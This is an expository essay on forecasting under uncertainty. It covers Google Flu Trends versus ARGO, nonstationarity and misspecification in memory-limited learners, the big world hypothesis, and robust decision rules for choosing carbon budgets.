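Yang and colleagues proposed ARGO, a much more complicated model that adapts quickly. It estimates the current rate from the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks and the frequencies of 100 searches. Every week it refits all its weights using only the latest 104 weeks. It therefore has more weights than data points, so many settings of the weights would fit perfectly. To choose among them, ARGO penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. On average it used 14 searches a week, and it often gave no weight to irrelevant ones such as "basketball standings".

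The table compares ARGO with four alternatives. Each number is the method's average absolute error divided by that of the last-week rule, so a number below 1 means the method did better than the rule.

| Method | 2009–2015 | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 1.26 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Searches, refitted weekly | 1.05 | 1.01 | 2.21 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
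| Last three CDC figures, refitted weekly | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| The same plus Google's estimate | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

ARGO beat the last-week rule in every season, so a complicated model can work well in this setting if it adapts. When H1N1 appeared, ARGO's estimate was too low at first because the CDC's past figures showed no sign of an outbreak, but it recovered quickly by shifting some weight from those figures to the searches the next week. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends.

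The second row is the most informative about causes. Its method, from an earlier paper by Santillana and colleagues, uses searches but not the CDC's past figures as inputs, and refits the searches' weights on recent data. In 2012–13 its error was about 80% lower than Google's. This suggests that the searches still contained useful information and that the old weights had become wrong, which fits nonstationarity best. But refitting can also help a misspecified model, by giving it a new approximation for each period. Refitting helped much less in 2011–12, when the method's error was still more than twice that of the last-week rule.

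ARGO's remaining advantage is harder to interpret because the model addresses all three diagnoses at once. It adds a yearly cycle, uses the CDC's recent figures, selects searches strictly and updates its weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change to the search engine would still harm ARGO's estimates, but they expect it to recover quickly.

### Was the failure as bad as it looked?

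Based on figures from Yang and colleagues, the 33 weeks of the 2012–13 season account for about 45% of Google's total absolute error over 328 weeks. Without those weeks, Google's average error would be about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for the last-week rule.

In March 2014, Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* reported a preliminary analysis by Lazer and colleagues suggesting that Google's latest changes had not solved the problem. For the completed season, however, the table shows that Google's estimates were slightly more accurate than the last-week rule.

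Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged the system against goals its designers never had. Kandula and Shaman tested it as a supplement to the CDC's first-release figures, nationally and in ten regions. They corrected Google's current estimate using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that also took in both sources' figures from the previous three weeks. With 2012–13 excluded, the correction reduced the mean squared error of Google's estimates by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. The CDC's figures alone, used to estimate one week ahead, had an error of 0.301.

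In 2012–13 the correction reduced the error by 89%, from 5.75 to 0.62, although the paper's abstract gives 80%. This would have prevented the worst estimates, but the CDC's figures alone had a lower error that season, 0.43. Kandula and Shaman also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figure for the same week, but their season-by-season results suggest the opposite in four of the five seasons.

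Even so, the searches added information. Adding Google's corrected estimates to forecasts one to four weeks ahead lowered their squared error by about 20% over all five seasons. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also found that adding Google's estimates to a constantly updated model of past flu levels reduced its average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used. In the ARGO comparison, the equivalent gain was only 4%. These results count against the idea that all 45 of Google's searches had matched flu levels only by coincidence, but they don't show how many of the searches were useful or whether their meaning had changed.

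### Evidence that would separate the diagnoses

To test for underspecification, researchers could build many models from different searches that fit equally well up to 2008, leave them unchanged, and compare their estimates for 2009 and 2012–13. If some stayed accurate while others failed, the failures would come from the choice among searches that had fit equally well. If all the models failed in the same way, misspecification or nonstationarity would be more likely. Cook and colleagues' three single searches are a small version of this test for 2009.

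Those two are harder to separate. It would help to fit ARGO once, with all its inputs, and never refit it. If it stayed accurate, the main problem would be the inputs missing from Google's formula. If it became less accurate over time, the relation between searching and illness had probably changed. Yang and colleagues refitted every alternative to Google's system each week, so their comparison can't be used to separate the two.

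Google could also have measured the effect of its own changes by showing suggested searches to a random half of its users. If those users looked up flu more often than the others during the same week, neither illness nor news coverage could explain the difference. Outsiders can't run this experiment, and Google never published the full list of searches behind its estimates. It has since given researchers access to data on search trends, so they can run tests with other searches. Katsikopoulos and colleagues say it is difficult to determine how the causes interacted, partly because the algorithm was kept secret.

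## A small agent in a large world: how one kind becomes another

Even complete search records might not show which label fits the failure of Google Flu Trends, because each label describes a process and a learner together. Suppose people always responded to news about flu with the same burst of searches. A model that included news coverage could describe their searches with one fixed relation, but in a model without it, the relation would seem to keep changing.

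### Four learners in one world

Someone tosses the 0.7 coin 100 times, then the 0.3 coin 100 times, and repeats this cycle forever. The table shows how four learners fare.

| What the learner considers possible | What it faces | Loss in bits per toss |
|---|---|---|
| The true cycle | Stochasticity | 0.881 |
| A swap every 100 tosses, or every 150 | Underspecification at first | 1.000 on toss 101, soon back to 0.881 |
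| One permanent coin, either 0.7 or 0.3 | Nonstationarity | 1.126 in the long run |
| One fair coin | Misspecification | 1.000 |

The second learner can't choose between its hypotheses after 90 tosses, because both have predicted the 0.7 coin throughout. The tie adds no loss until toss 101, when the hypotheses disagree and the learner gives heads a probability of 1/2. Ten tosses later, the odds in favor of the true cycle are typically about 30 to one. By the bound on a mixture's loss, the tie adds at most 1 bit of loss in total.

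The third learner is the two-coin learner, which spends most of each stretch with the 0.3 coin recovering from the stretch before.

The fourth learner does better than the third, although its only hypothesis is wrong on every toss. It treats as noise 0.119 bits per toss that the first learner can predict. Comparing its actual loss with its expected loss doesn't reveal the error, because both are exactly 1 bit per toss. To detect the error, it would have to look for patterns in the tosses, such as runs of ten heads, which occur about 13 times as often as with a fair coin.

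### Too little memory for a fixed rule

To use the true rule, the first learner has to track which of the cycle's 200 tosses it is on, which takes 8 bits of memory. A learner with less memory can't do this even if someone tells it the rule. The next table gives the loss for some simple methods that use less memory.

| Memory | What the learner stores | Loss in bits per toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.000 |
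| 1 bit | The last toss | 0.982 |
| 2 bits | A score with four levels, which rises after heads and falls after tails | 0.946 |
| 8 bits | Its place in the cycle | 0.881 |

With 1 bit, the learner gives heads a probability of 0.58 after a head and 0.42 after a tail. It has to keep revising its prediction to beat the learner that always predicts 1/2, even though the rule behind the tosses never changes.

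Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into a definition. A world is nonstationary with respect to an agent if

I(next observation; later observations | the agent's memory)

does not fall to zero, however long the agent has been learning. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent joins the coin cycle at an unknown point. If it remembers everything, it eventually works out its place and keeps count, and from then on no toss tells it anything about later ones. The world is stationary for this agent. For an agent that remembers only the last toss, each new head is further evidence that the 0.7 coin is in use and more heads will follow. The same world is nonstationary for this agent.

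Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton believe that agents are often in the second position. According to the big world hypothesis they published in 2024, the world is far larger than any agent in it, so agents have to approximate and keep adapting. In its summary of an earlier talk by Javed, the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023) states the claim more narrowly, saying that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best way to act even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are promising for such problems.

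Kumar and colleagues illustrate a big world with Rule 110, a row of cells that are each black or white. At every step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, according to a fixed table with eight entries. The rule is deterministic and can carry out any computation. Influence spreads by one cell per step in each direction, so a cell's colour 100 steps from now can depend on 201 cells today. An agent that sees or remembers only 50 of them has to guess. In tests with neural networks, prediction error fell approximately as a power of the network's depth, so adding layers kept improving the predictions.

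Details that an agent leaves out can look like noise or like change, depending on how long their influence lasts. In the coin cycle, the same coin is used for 100 tosses, so the agent can benefit from tracking which one is in use. If someone chose the coin at random before every toss, the tosses would look to the agent like those of a single fair coin.

According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), Sutton and colleagues found in 2007 that an algorithm that kept tracking its current situation could beat one that converged to the best permanent solution, even on a stationary task. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why this can happen. An agent that can't store everything it needs should aim to know what is useful now, and what is useful changes even when the world's laws stay the same.

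Limited memory alone does not make it necessary to replace old information with new. Kumar and colleagues note that if every part of the past is equally informative about the future, doing so may be no better than ignoring the new information.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models trained in different ways are converging on a shared representation of reality. If so, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds might learn the rules of the real one and have little need to adapt later. Defenders of the big world hypothesis can reply that more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to model. Both views could be right about different problems, since eight bits are enough for the coin cycle but no practical amount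 of memory would be enough for a long forecast of everything that affects a city's traffic.

### An agent made of the world's own cells

Most theories of limited agents impose the limit as an explicit constraint, such as a cap on memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

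The environment can carry out any computation and follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. It occupies a finite group of cells, and the grid's rule carries out all of its computation. Some of these cells receive its input, some carry its output, and the rest hold its memory, including everything it has learned.

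Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if only the input cells can influence the agent's internal cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent that sees part of its environment. They also prove that there are behaviours it cannot produce, because its internal states are finite in number. For example, an agent with seven internal cells has 128 states, too few to keep its place in the coin cycle. A larger agent could do so, but the grid would still be larger than the agent. (An agent inside its world can't hold a complete picture of that world, as Demski and Garrabrant argued.)

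To measure how well an agent adapts, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity over some number of future steps:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour here means the sequence of inputs and outputs. K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and the second term is that length when the program can also read the past. Over 1,000 steps with one bit of behaviour each, an agent that always does the same thing has an interactivity near zero, because a very short program describes its future with or without the past. An agent that behaves randomly also scores near zero, because both programs need about 1,000 bits. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from the past.

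Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the highest possible interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of the agent's capacity and its full capacity. They describe the claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting as speculative. One reason to doubt it is that an agent could store 1,000 random bits and replay them forever. It would score nearly 1,000 over the next 1,000 steps, although it had stopped learning.

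No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent gets a predictor of its own future behaviour. Over the next few steps, one copy of the predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the score becomes

squared errors of the frozen copy − squared errors of the learning copy

The replaying agent would score poorly on this measure, because once its predictor had learned as much of the loop as it could, freezing the predictor would make little difference.

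Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, on this second measure, an agent of any capacity that tries to maximise its score does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular. Once the predictor has learned this behaviour, the frozen copy does as well as the one that keeps learning.

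The first half of this argument follows directly from the definition of the score. The theorem also covers only agents whose goal is interactivity. If a learner's goal is instead to predict the coin cycle, and it knows the rule and has enough memory, it must keep counting but has nothing more to learn. The theorem therefore gives researchers a task on which learning never ends, but it doesn't prove that every agent inside a large world needs to keep learning.

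### Linear and nonlinear networks

Lewandowski and colleagues used that task to compare neural networks. The experiment had no outside world. The agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and its output was the next action. At every step it simulated its next ten actions, compared the errors of the frozen and learning predictors on them, and adjusted its policy to widen the gap. It then took one action and updated the predictor. The agent therefore created the nonstationarity itself, because it had to keep behaving in new ways that its predictor could still learn.

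The predictor was linear throughout, so each of its outputs was a weighted sum of its inputs. The policy was a network with several layers, either all linear or with ReLU, a standard nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. Stacking linear layers doesn't let a network represent anything that a single layer can't, but it changes how the network learns.

The linear policy sustained its interactivity. Its actions followed a wave whose pattern gradually changed, so a fixed linear predictor could track them only briefly, and tracking them for longer required a predictor that kept learning. The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. Adding width to the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, and adding depth raised it a lot.

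Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to learn less well after long training on changing data. Earlier work found that linear methods avoid it. However, looking ten steps ahead made their networks, which had at most four layers, behave like networks with up to 40. Such depth can make training unstable, and they acknowledge that it could explain part of the difference. Pairing every policy with a linear predictor may also have favoured the linear policy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that linear networks would adapt better to a large external world, where a network also has to represent complicated relations.

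### Is nonstationarity only misspecification?

Nonstationarity is formally a kind of misspecification, as the first example of swapped coins showed. The two-coin learner's long-run loss is 1.126 bits per toss on both the slow cycle and the alternating sequence, because its total loss depends only on the numbers of heads and tails.

But forgetting helps only on the slow cycle. If the learner uses fixed-share and moves 1% of each coin's weight to the other after every toss, its loss falls to at most about 0.96 bits per toss on the slow cycle but stays at about 1.12 on the alternating sequence.

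The two cases differ only in degree. Starting from even odds, the learner needs about ten tosses to become fairly sure which coin it has. If each coin stays for 100 tosses, the learner is fairly sure for most of them. If each coin stayed for only five, the next swap would usually come before the learner was fairly sure, and it would need a hypothesis about the pattern.

Nonstationarity also becomes indistinguishable from stochasticity when changes are fast and random. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows this for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Suppose one option pays 1 with a probability that is reset to 0 or 1, with equal chance, before every choice. Researchers would usually call this bandit nonstationary because its reward probabilities change over time, but its payments are exactly those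 of a fair coin that never changes.

The choice of label affects how researchers judge an agent. Suppose the only other option pays 1 with a fixed probability of 0.8. An agent does best by choosing it every time, which earns 0.8 on average. A common standard for nonstationary bandits compares the agent with someone who knows the current probabilities and so earns 0.9 on average. By that standard, even the best possible agent falls short by an average of 0.1 per choice forever. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a definition based only on the rewards, so that two bandits an agent could never tell apart get the same label.

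Some of the confusion arises because "nonstationary" has two meanings. In probability theory, a process is stationary if the probabilities for any series of observations stay the same when the series starts later. Bandit researchers, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out, call a problem nonstationary if it has a hidden state that may change from one moment to the next. The coin cycle, entered at a random point, is stationary in the first sense and nonstationary in the second.

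### Is stochasticity a property of the world?

The learner that models the tosses only as a fair coin could reduce its loss from 1 bit to 0.881 with a counter showing the position in the cycle. Measuring how the tosser's hand moves might reduce it further. If every new measurement makes some of the noise predictable, perhaps noise is only what a learner hasn't measured.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, take a similar view of risk in engineering. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. So two engineers with different instruments could classify the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

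But once the available inputs are fixed, the probabilities don't depend on what anyone knows or plans to do. At position 50 of the cycle, heads has a probability of 0.7 even if every learner believes the coin is fair. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly defines aleatoric uncertainty through the random relation between an output and specified inputs, though it acknowledges that which uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. Stochasticity is therefore a property of the world relative to a choice of inputs, and for events such as radioactive decay it may remain whichever inputs are chosen.

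A new input reduces this uncertainty on average but can increase it in a particular case. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a home will sell. If 90% of homes sell, the uncertainty about an unspecified home is 0.469 bits. Learning that the home is a penthouse on Park Avenue may move the probability closer to a half, where the uncertainty is 1 bit.

The distinction also matters in practice because the remedies differ. Heiss and colleagues explain that collecting more examples reduces epistemic uncertainty but leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Measuring more features of each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty, because the learner has more to learn.

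The counter shows this trade-off. Suppose a learner has the counter but doesn't know the rule, so it estimates a separate probability of heads for each of the 200 positions, starting with every probability equally likely. In the first cycle it loses 1 bit per toss, the same as a learner that always predicts 1/2. In the second cycle it loses 1.005 bits per toss, because it has seen only one toss at each position and gives that toss too much weight. The counter first helps in the third cycle, when the loss falls to 0.994 bits, and over many more cycles the loss approaches 0.881. A learner without the counter that always predicts 1/2 would still lose 1 bit per toss after a million cycles. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also defend the distinction on practical grounds, even though they make it depend on the modeller.

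### A taxonomy that puts drift under stochasticity

Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) divide uncertainty differently, putting five types under the single heading of stochasticity. Their benchmark, *STORI*, is a set of modified Atari games for testing learning agents. They tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a simulation of the game, called a world model, and practise in it. The table lists the changes to Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks. For each change, it gives the average scores and the nearest of the four kinds of uncertainty.

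| STORI type | Change to the game | Nearest kind | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-dependent noise | A random action replaces the chosen one 30% of the time | Stochasticity | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Random events | A block survives a hit 25% of the time | Stochasticity | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Concept drift | The ball becomes invisible in most places after 300 steps | Nonstationarity | 14.9 | 20.5 |
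| Representation learning | None; the agent sees the ordinary screen | No counterpart | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| Missing variables | The ball is invisible in most places throughout | Depends on the agent's memory | 10.7 | 12.1 |

Each score averages only three training runs. DreamerV3's score on the ordinary game varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42, so the size of its drop is uncertain.

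Underspecification and misspecification have no place in this list because it classifies games without reference to the hypotheses an agent can represent. But Barsainyan and colleagues do separate real randomness from missing information. They split the variance of what happens next, given what the agent observes, into two parts:

average variance within each true state + variance between the averages of the true states

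If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, each toss in the coin cycle has a variance of 0.25 for a learner that sees no counter and remembers nothing. The randomness of the toss contributes 0.21, and not knowing which coin is in use contributes 0.04. Only the 0.04 would disappear if the learner knew its position in the cycle.

Barsainyan and colleagues group these types under a single heading, but they also describe a different challenge for each. A world model has to predict the right spread of outcomes for random events, keep updating or detect the change under drift, and use the history of observations when variables are missing.

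In their tests, the world models had trouble with the first two challenges. In the bank-robbing game BankHeist, random events raised the true variance by about 300, but the variance predicted by both models hardly rose. Barsainyan and colleagues describe this as underestimating variance by a factor of 300, although 300 is a difference, not a ratio. The random event moved the robber to another city with a probability of 0.001 per step, so a test of 1,000 steps would contain only about one such event on average. The evidence on drift is more direct. After the game changed, the models' prediction errors were five to seven times as large.

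Even the drift label depends on the agent. In two of the games, the rules alternate every 600 steps, so an agent that knew the pattern and could count the steps could predict each change. Similarly, in Boxing, where the opponent became invisible most of the time after the first 300 steps, one of DreamerV3's three training runs learned to score as many points as it could before then.

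## Climate policy: choosing when every model may be wrong

The learners so far have mostly had to make predictions. A government also has to choose how much to limit carbon emissions, before anyone knows which predictions about warming and its costs are right. Unlike a cautious classifier, it can't abstain, because setting no limit is also a choice.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they have no way to measure them. A champagne maker faces risk from bursting bottles, because a nearly constant share of them burst and the loss becomes an ordinary cost. Someone who launches an entirely new product faces uncertainty, because no comparable record exists.

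Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, divide Knight's uncertainty in two, which gives three layers:

- Risk: the outcome is unknown, but the decision-maker knows its probability.
- Ambiguity: there are several models, and the decision-maker doesn't know how much weight to give each.
- Misspecification: the models may give wrong probabilities in ways nobody knows.

Risk is stochasticity, and misspecification has the same meaning as before. Ambiguity is close to underspecification but not identical. The two-coin learner doesn't know which coin it has, but it starts by giving each a definite weight of one half, so it faces underspecification without ambiguity. It would also face ambiguity if it had no good reason to prefer even weights to any others.

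Nonstationarity has no layer of its own. If a model includes a 5% chance that the mean will drop, the drop is a risk. If several models disagree about when it will happen, the timing is ambiguous. If no model allows for a drop that happens, the models are misspecified. In a 2023 article with the same title, Hansen and Sargent extend their theory to many periods and let the model's error vary between periods. This offers some protection against unforeseen change, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has become outdated from one that was always wrong.

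### A penalty for distorting the model

Suppose a decision-maker has one model, which gives probabilities p, but doesn't fully trust it. Hansen and Sargent adapt a method from control engineering. The decision-maker imagines an opponent who replaces p with other probabilities q to make the chosen option look as bad as possible. The opponent pays a penalty for doing so, and the option's value is the lowest that the opponent can make

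expected payoff under q + θ × KL(q‖p)

The KL divergence, here in natural logarithms, is the extra log loss the model would incur if q were true. Small errors that data would rarely reveal therefore cost the opponent little, while glaring ones cost a lot. A larger θ means more trust in the model. If u is the payoff and E is the average under the model's own probabilities, the lowest value is

−θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)]

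The opponent reaches it by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(−u/θ) and rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

For example, suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and a safe option pays 8. The gamble has the higher expected value, 9. With θ = 5, the opponent multiplies the probability of winning 10 by exp(−2), or 0.135, and the probability of winning nothing by 1. This gives 0.122 and 0.100, so after rescaling the chance of winning nothing is 0.100/0.222, or about 0.45. The expected payoff falls to 5.49. The KL divergence is 0.41, so the penalty adds back 2.04 and the gamble is worth 7.53. The decision-maker takes the safe option because it pays 8 regardless of the probabilities.

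| θ | Value of the gamble | Implied chance of winning nothing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 9.00 | 0.10 | Gamble |
| 20 | 8.74 | 0.15 | Gamble |
| 10 | 8.41 | 0.23 | Gamble |
| 5 | 7.53 | 0.45 | Safe option |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.9996 | Safe option |

The choice switches when θ is about 6.6, where the implied chance of winning nothing is about one in three.

### Choosing θ

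θ measures how much the decision-maker distrusts the model, so no experiment can reveal its right value. Hansen and Sargent recommend trying several values and inspecting the implied probabilities, an idea they trace to the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the model's figure of 0.10 comes from 20 earlier gambles, of which two paid nothing. With θ = 5, the implied chance of winning nothing is 0.45. If that were the true chance, two or fewer of the 20 gambles would pay nothing only about once in 1,000 times, so θ = 5 looks too cautious. With θ = 20, the implied chance is 0.15, and two out of 20 would not be unusual. But if the 0.10 is only an expert's guess about something that has never happened, even 0.45 may be worth taking seriously.

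The value of θ also depends on the units. Someone who counts payoffs in pence needs a θ 100 times as large as someone who counts them in pounds. For the same reason, a fixed θ implies more caution when the stakes are higher. If every payoff in the example were a tenth as large, the gamble would be worth 0.89 with θ = 5 and beat the safe payoff of 0.8.

### Ten models of the climate and the economy

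Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, apply this rule to the choice of a carbon budget and an overshoot. The carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide the world may emit by 2100. The overshoot is the amount by which emissions may temporarily exceed the budget if the world later removes enough carbon dioxide from the air to return to it. They consider budgets from 750 to 2,000 billion tonnes and overshoots of up to 200 billion tonnes.

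To estimate the cost of cutting emissions, they use 288 scenarios from five integrated assessment models, which are simulations that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. They fit a statistical approximation to each model to estimate costs for budgets between those in the scenarios. They then pair each of the five with each of two accounts of the damage from warming, which gives ten models. In one account, warming lowers the level of output in a given year, while in the other it lowers the growth rate, so losses accumulate.

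The payoff is the world's total output from 2020 to 2100, minus climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Ghirri and colleagues discount later output by 3% a year, so a dollar in 2100 counts for about nine cents. Each model gives a range of payoffs for each policy, because it treats the climate's response to emissions, the cost of cutting them and the damage from warming as random.

Three rules then separate the layers. The first averages the ten models with equal weights, which treats ambiguity as if it were risk. The second judges each policy by the model that gives it the lowest expected payoff, which is a cautious response to ambiguity but assumes that one of the models is right. The third also lets the opponent distort the models, and penalizes each distortion according to its distance from the nearest model. This is equivalent to valuing a policy under each model with the formula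 above and taking the lowest result.

The gamble can illustrate all three. Suppose one model gives a 5% chance of winning nothing and another gives 15%. The last column shows what each rule implies for the climate.

| Rule | Value of the gamble | Recommended carbon budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 9.0 | The benchmark |
| Worst model | 8.5 | Looser than the benchmark |
| Worst model, with distortions (θ = 5 for the gamble) | 6.6 | Tighter than under the worst model alone |

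Caution about ambiguity and caution about misspecification therefore have opposite effects on the budget. The worst-model rule loosens it because one of the five simulations, AIM, projects much higher costs for cutting emissions than the others. When Ghirri and colleagues leave out AIM, the loosening disappears, and averaging the models gives the least strict targets. Distrust of all the models tightens the budget because the range of possible damage widens rapidly as the world warms. At high levels of distrust, the target becomes net-zero emissions by 2050, the earliest possible date.

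The recommended overshoot also depends on the choice of rule. With a budget of 800 billion tonnes, which is consistent with the Paris Agreement, it ranges from 50 to 140 billion tonnes. The paper's conclusion that distrust reduces overshoot holds only for a fixed budget. Distrust also leads to stricter budgets, which are harder to meet without overshoot, so total overshoot rises when the budget can change. Preliminary results in *Ambiguity and model misspecification with potentially disruptive mitigation options* (Daumas, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) suggest that caution can reduce reliance on unproven technologies, such as those that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

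### Why damage matters most

A formula for normally distributed payoffs helps to explain the tighter budgets. If a model gives an option a mean payoff m with variance s², the rule values it at

m − s²/(2θ)

Distrust of the model therefore subtracts more from the value of options whose payoffs are more variable under the model. In the version where warming lowers the level of output, the loss is proportional to the square of the temperature rise. Warming of 1.5°C causes an average loss of 2.6% of output, and 2.1°C causes 5.0%. The standard deviation of the loss also roughly doubles, so its variance and the amount subtracted for distrust both almost quadruple.

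Ghirri and colleagues tested each source of randomness by replacing it with its central estimate. Fixing the climate's response to emissions or the cost of cutting them changed the recommendations only slightly. When they set climate damage to its central estimate, distrust mattered much less and the recommended policy became noticeably looser.

The rule therefore accounts for uncertainty about the models mostly through the uncertainty the models already include. If all ten models understated the uncertainty about damage, the rule would add too little caution. The target also depends on the discount rate. At 1% a year, later damage counts for more and every rule gives strict budgets, while at high rates the budgets are looser. Ghirri and colleagues found that distrust of the models still led to stricter policies at the other discount rates they tried, and when they left out AIM.

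### Doubts about the models as part of the prior

A Bayesian could object that the imagined opponent is unnecessary. If the gamble might fail more often than the model predicts, the decision-maker can add models in which it does, weight them and maximise the expected payoff.

With a single model, the rule is hard to distinguish from ordinary dislike of risk. Someone who trusts the model completely but maximises the average of −exp(−u/5) makes the same choices as the distrustful decision-maker with θ = 5. The two can differ when the decision-maker trusts some probabilities more than others. A distrustful decision-maker might accept the gamble if a roulette wheel with ten equal slots determined the result, but refuse it if the 0.9 came from an untested model. A Bayesian who gives the gamble a 0.10 chance of failure in both cases has to treat them alike.

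The Bayesian could raise the chance of failure to 0.45 for the untested model, but a ticket that pays 10 if the gamble fails would then be worth 4.5. The distrustful decision-maker would value the same ticket at only 0.45, because the opponent now lowers the probability of failure to about 0.015. A Bayesian would consider it inconsistent to be pessimistic about both sides of a bet. Hansen and Sargent reply that the opponent's probabilities, which depend on the payoffs, are a device for finding robust decisions, and that nobody has to believe them.

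They also argue that no prior can cover every possible error, because any prior over an infinite-dimensional set of distributions puts all its weight on a "meager" set, which is small in a technical sense. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a meager set can contain something arbitrarily close to every distribution, just as there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number on a line. The result therefore doesn't prove that such a prior would predict badly.

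A better reply is that people often can't state a precise prior. Hansen and Sargent quote a 1957 letter by Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, who wrote that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness if he knew of one, but despaired of finding it. Misspecification also makes the prior harder to interpret. If none of the ten climate models is true, a weight of one tenth can't be the probability that a model is true. Ghirri and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that the model is the best approximation to the truth. A Bayesian can use these weights, but still has to allow for the errors of the best approximation.

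### Caution about the wrong error

The possibility that the models are wrong can favor looser climate targets as well as stricter ones. AIM's high costs already led to a looser target under the worst-model rule. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, a research summary from the publisher KeAi, reports that aversion to ambiguity about the climate's sensitivity or economic damage increases emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost-effectiveness of the cuts reduces them.

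Caution can also push the same decision in both directions. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) models a planner who decides how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on research into a technology that would end emissions. The planner starts with equal weights on 144 climate models. The opponent can change those weights, which represents ambiguity, and can distort other parts of the model, which represents misspecification. A separate penalty limits each kind of change.

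As distrust grows, the planner first spends more on research and then, at extreme levels, less. Distrust makes research less attractive because success seems less likely, but success would remove a major source of uncertainty, which a planner who fears uncertainty values more. Barnett and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations of these mechanisms, not as estimates. In the 2024 version of their paper, they found that innovation was the most important source of uncertainty, whereas Ghirri and colleagues found that damage was. This difference may come from what each group chose to include, since the models of Ghirri and colleagues have no separate decision to fund a breakthrough.

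The rule can also be far too cautious about rare disasters. Suppose the gamble also carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100. This lowers its expected value by only about 0.0001. But with θ = 5, the opponent multiplies the probability of the loss by exp(20), or about 485 million. The implied probability of the loss rises to 0.9995, and the gamble's value falls from 7.53 to about −31.

Inspecting the implied probabilities would reveal this problem, since hardly anyone would treat a one-in-a-million event as almost certain. With θ = 50, the loss hardly matters, but the implied chance of winning nothing is only 0.12, barely above the model's 0.10, so the rule gives little protection against ordinary errors. A single value of θ can't always produce a sensible amount of caution about both the loss and ordinary errors.

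Hansen and Sargent accept that focusing on bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. Barnett and colleagues show how the decision changes with the penalty rather than choosing a single one, because they don't think researchers should decide how averse to uncertainty a society ought to be. For the gamble, that means reporting that the safe option is better only when θ is below 6.6. Testing each source of uncertainty separately, as both climate papers do, helps identify which errors the decision guards against, but neither method can determine which errors the models contain.

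### Outcomes nobody has described

If the model assigns zero probability to the loss of 100, the opponent can't introduce it, because zero multiplied by exp(20) is still zero. The gamble is again worth 7.53 instead of −31. Whether the model includes the loss therefore matters more than any reasonable choice of θ. A worst-case rule over a fixed set of distributions, like the one infra-Bayesian agents use, has the same limitation if every distribution in the set omits the loss.

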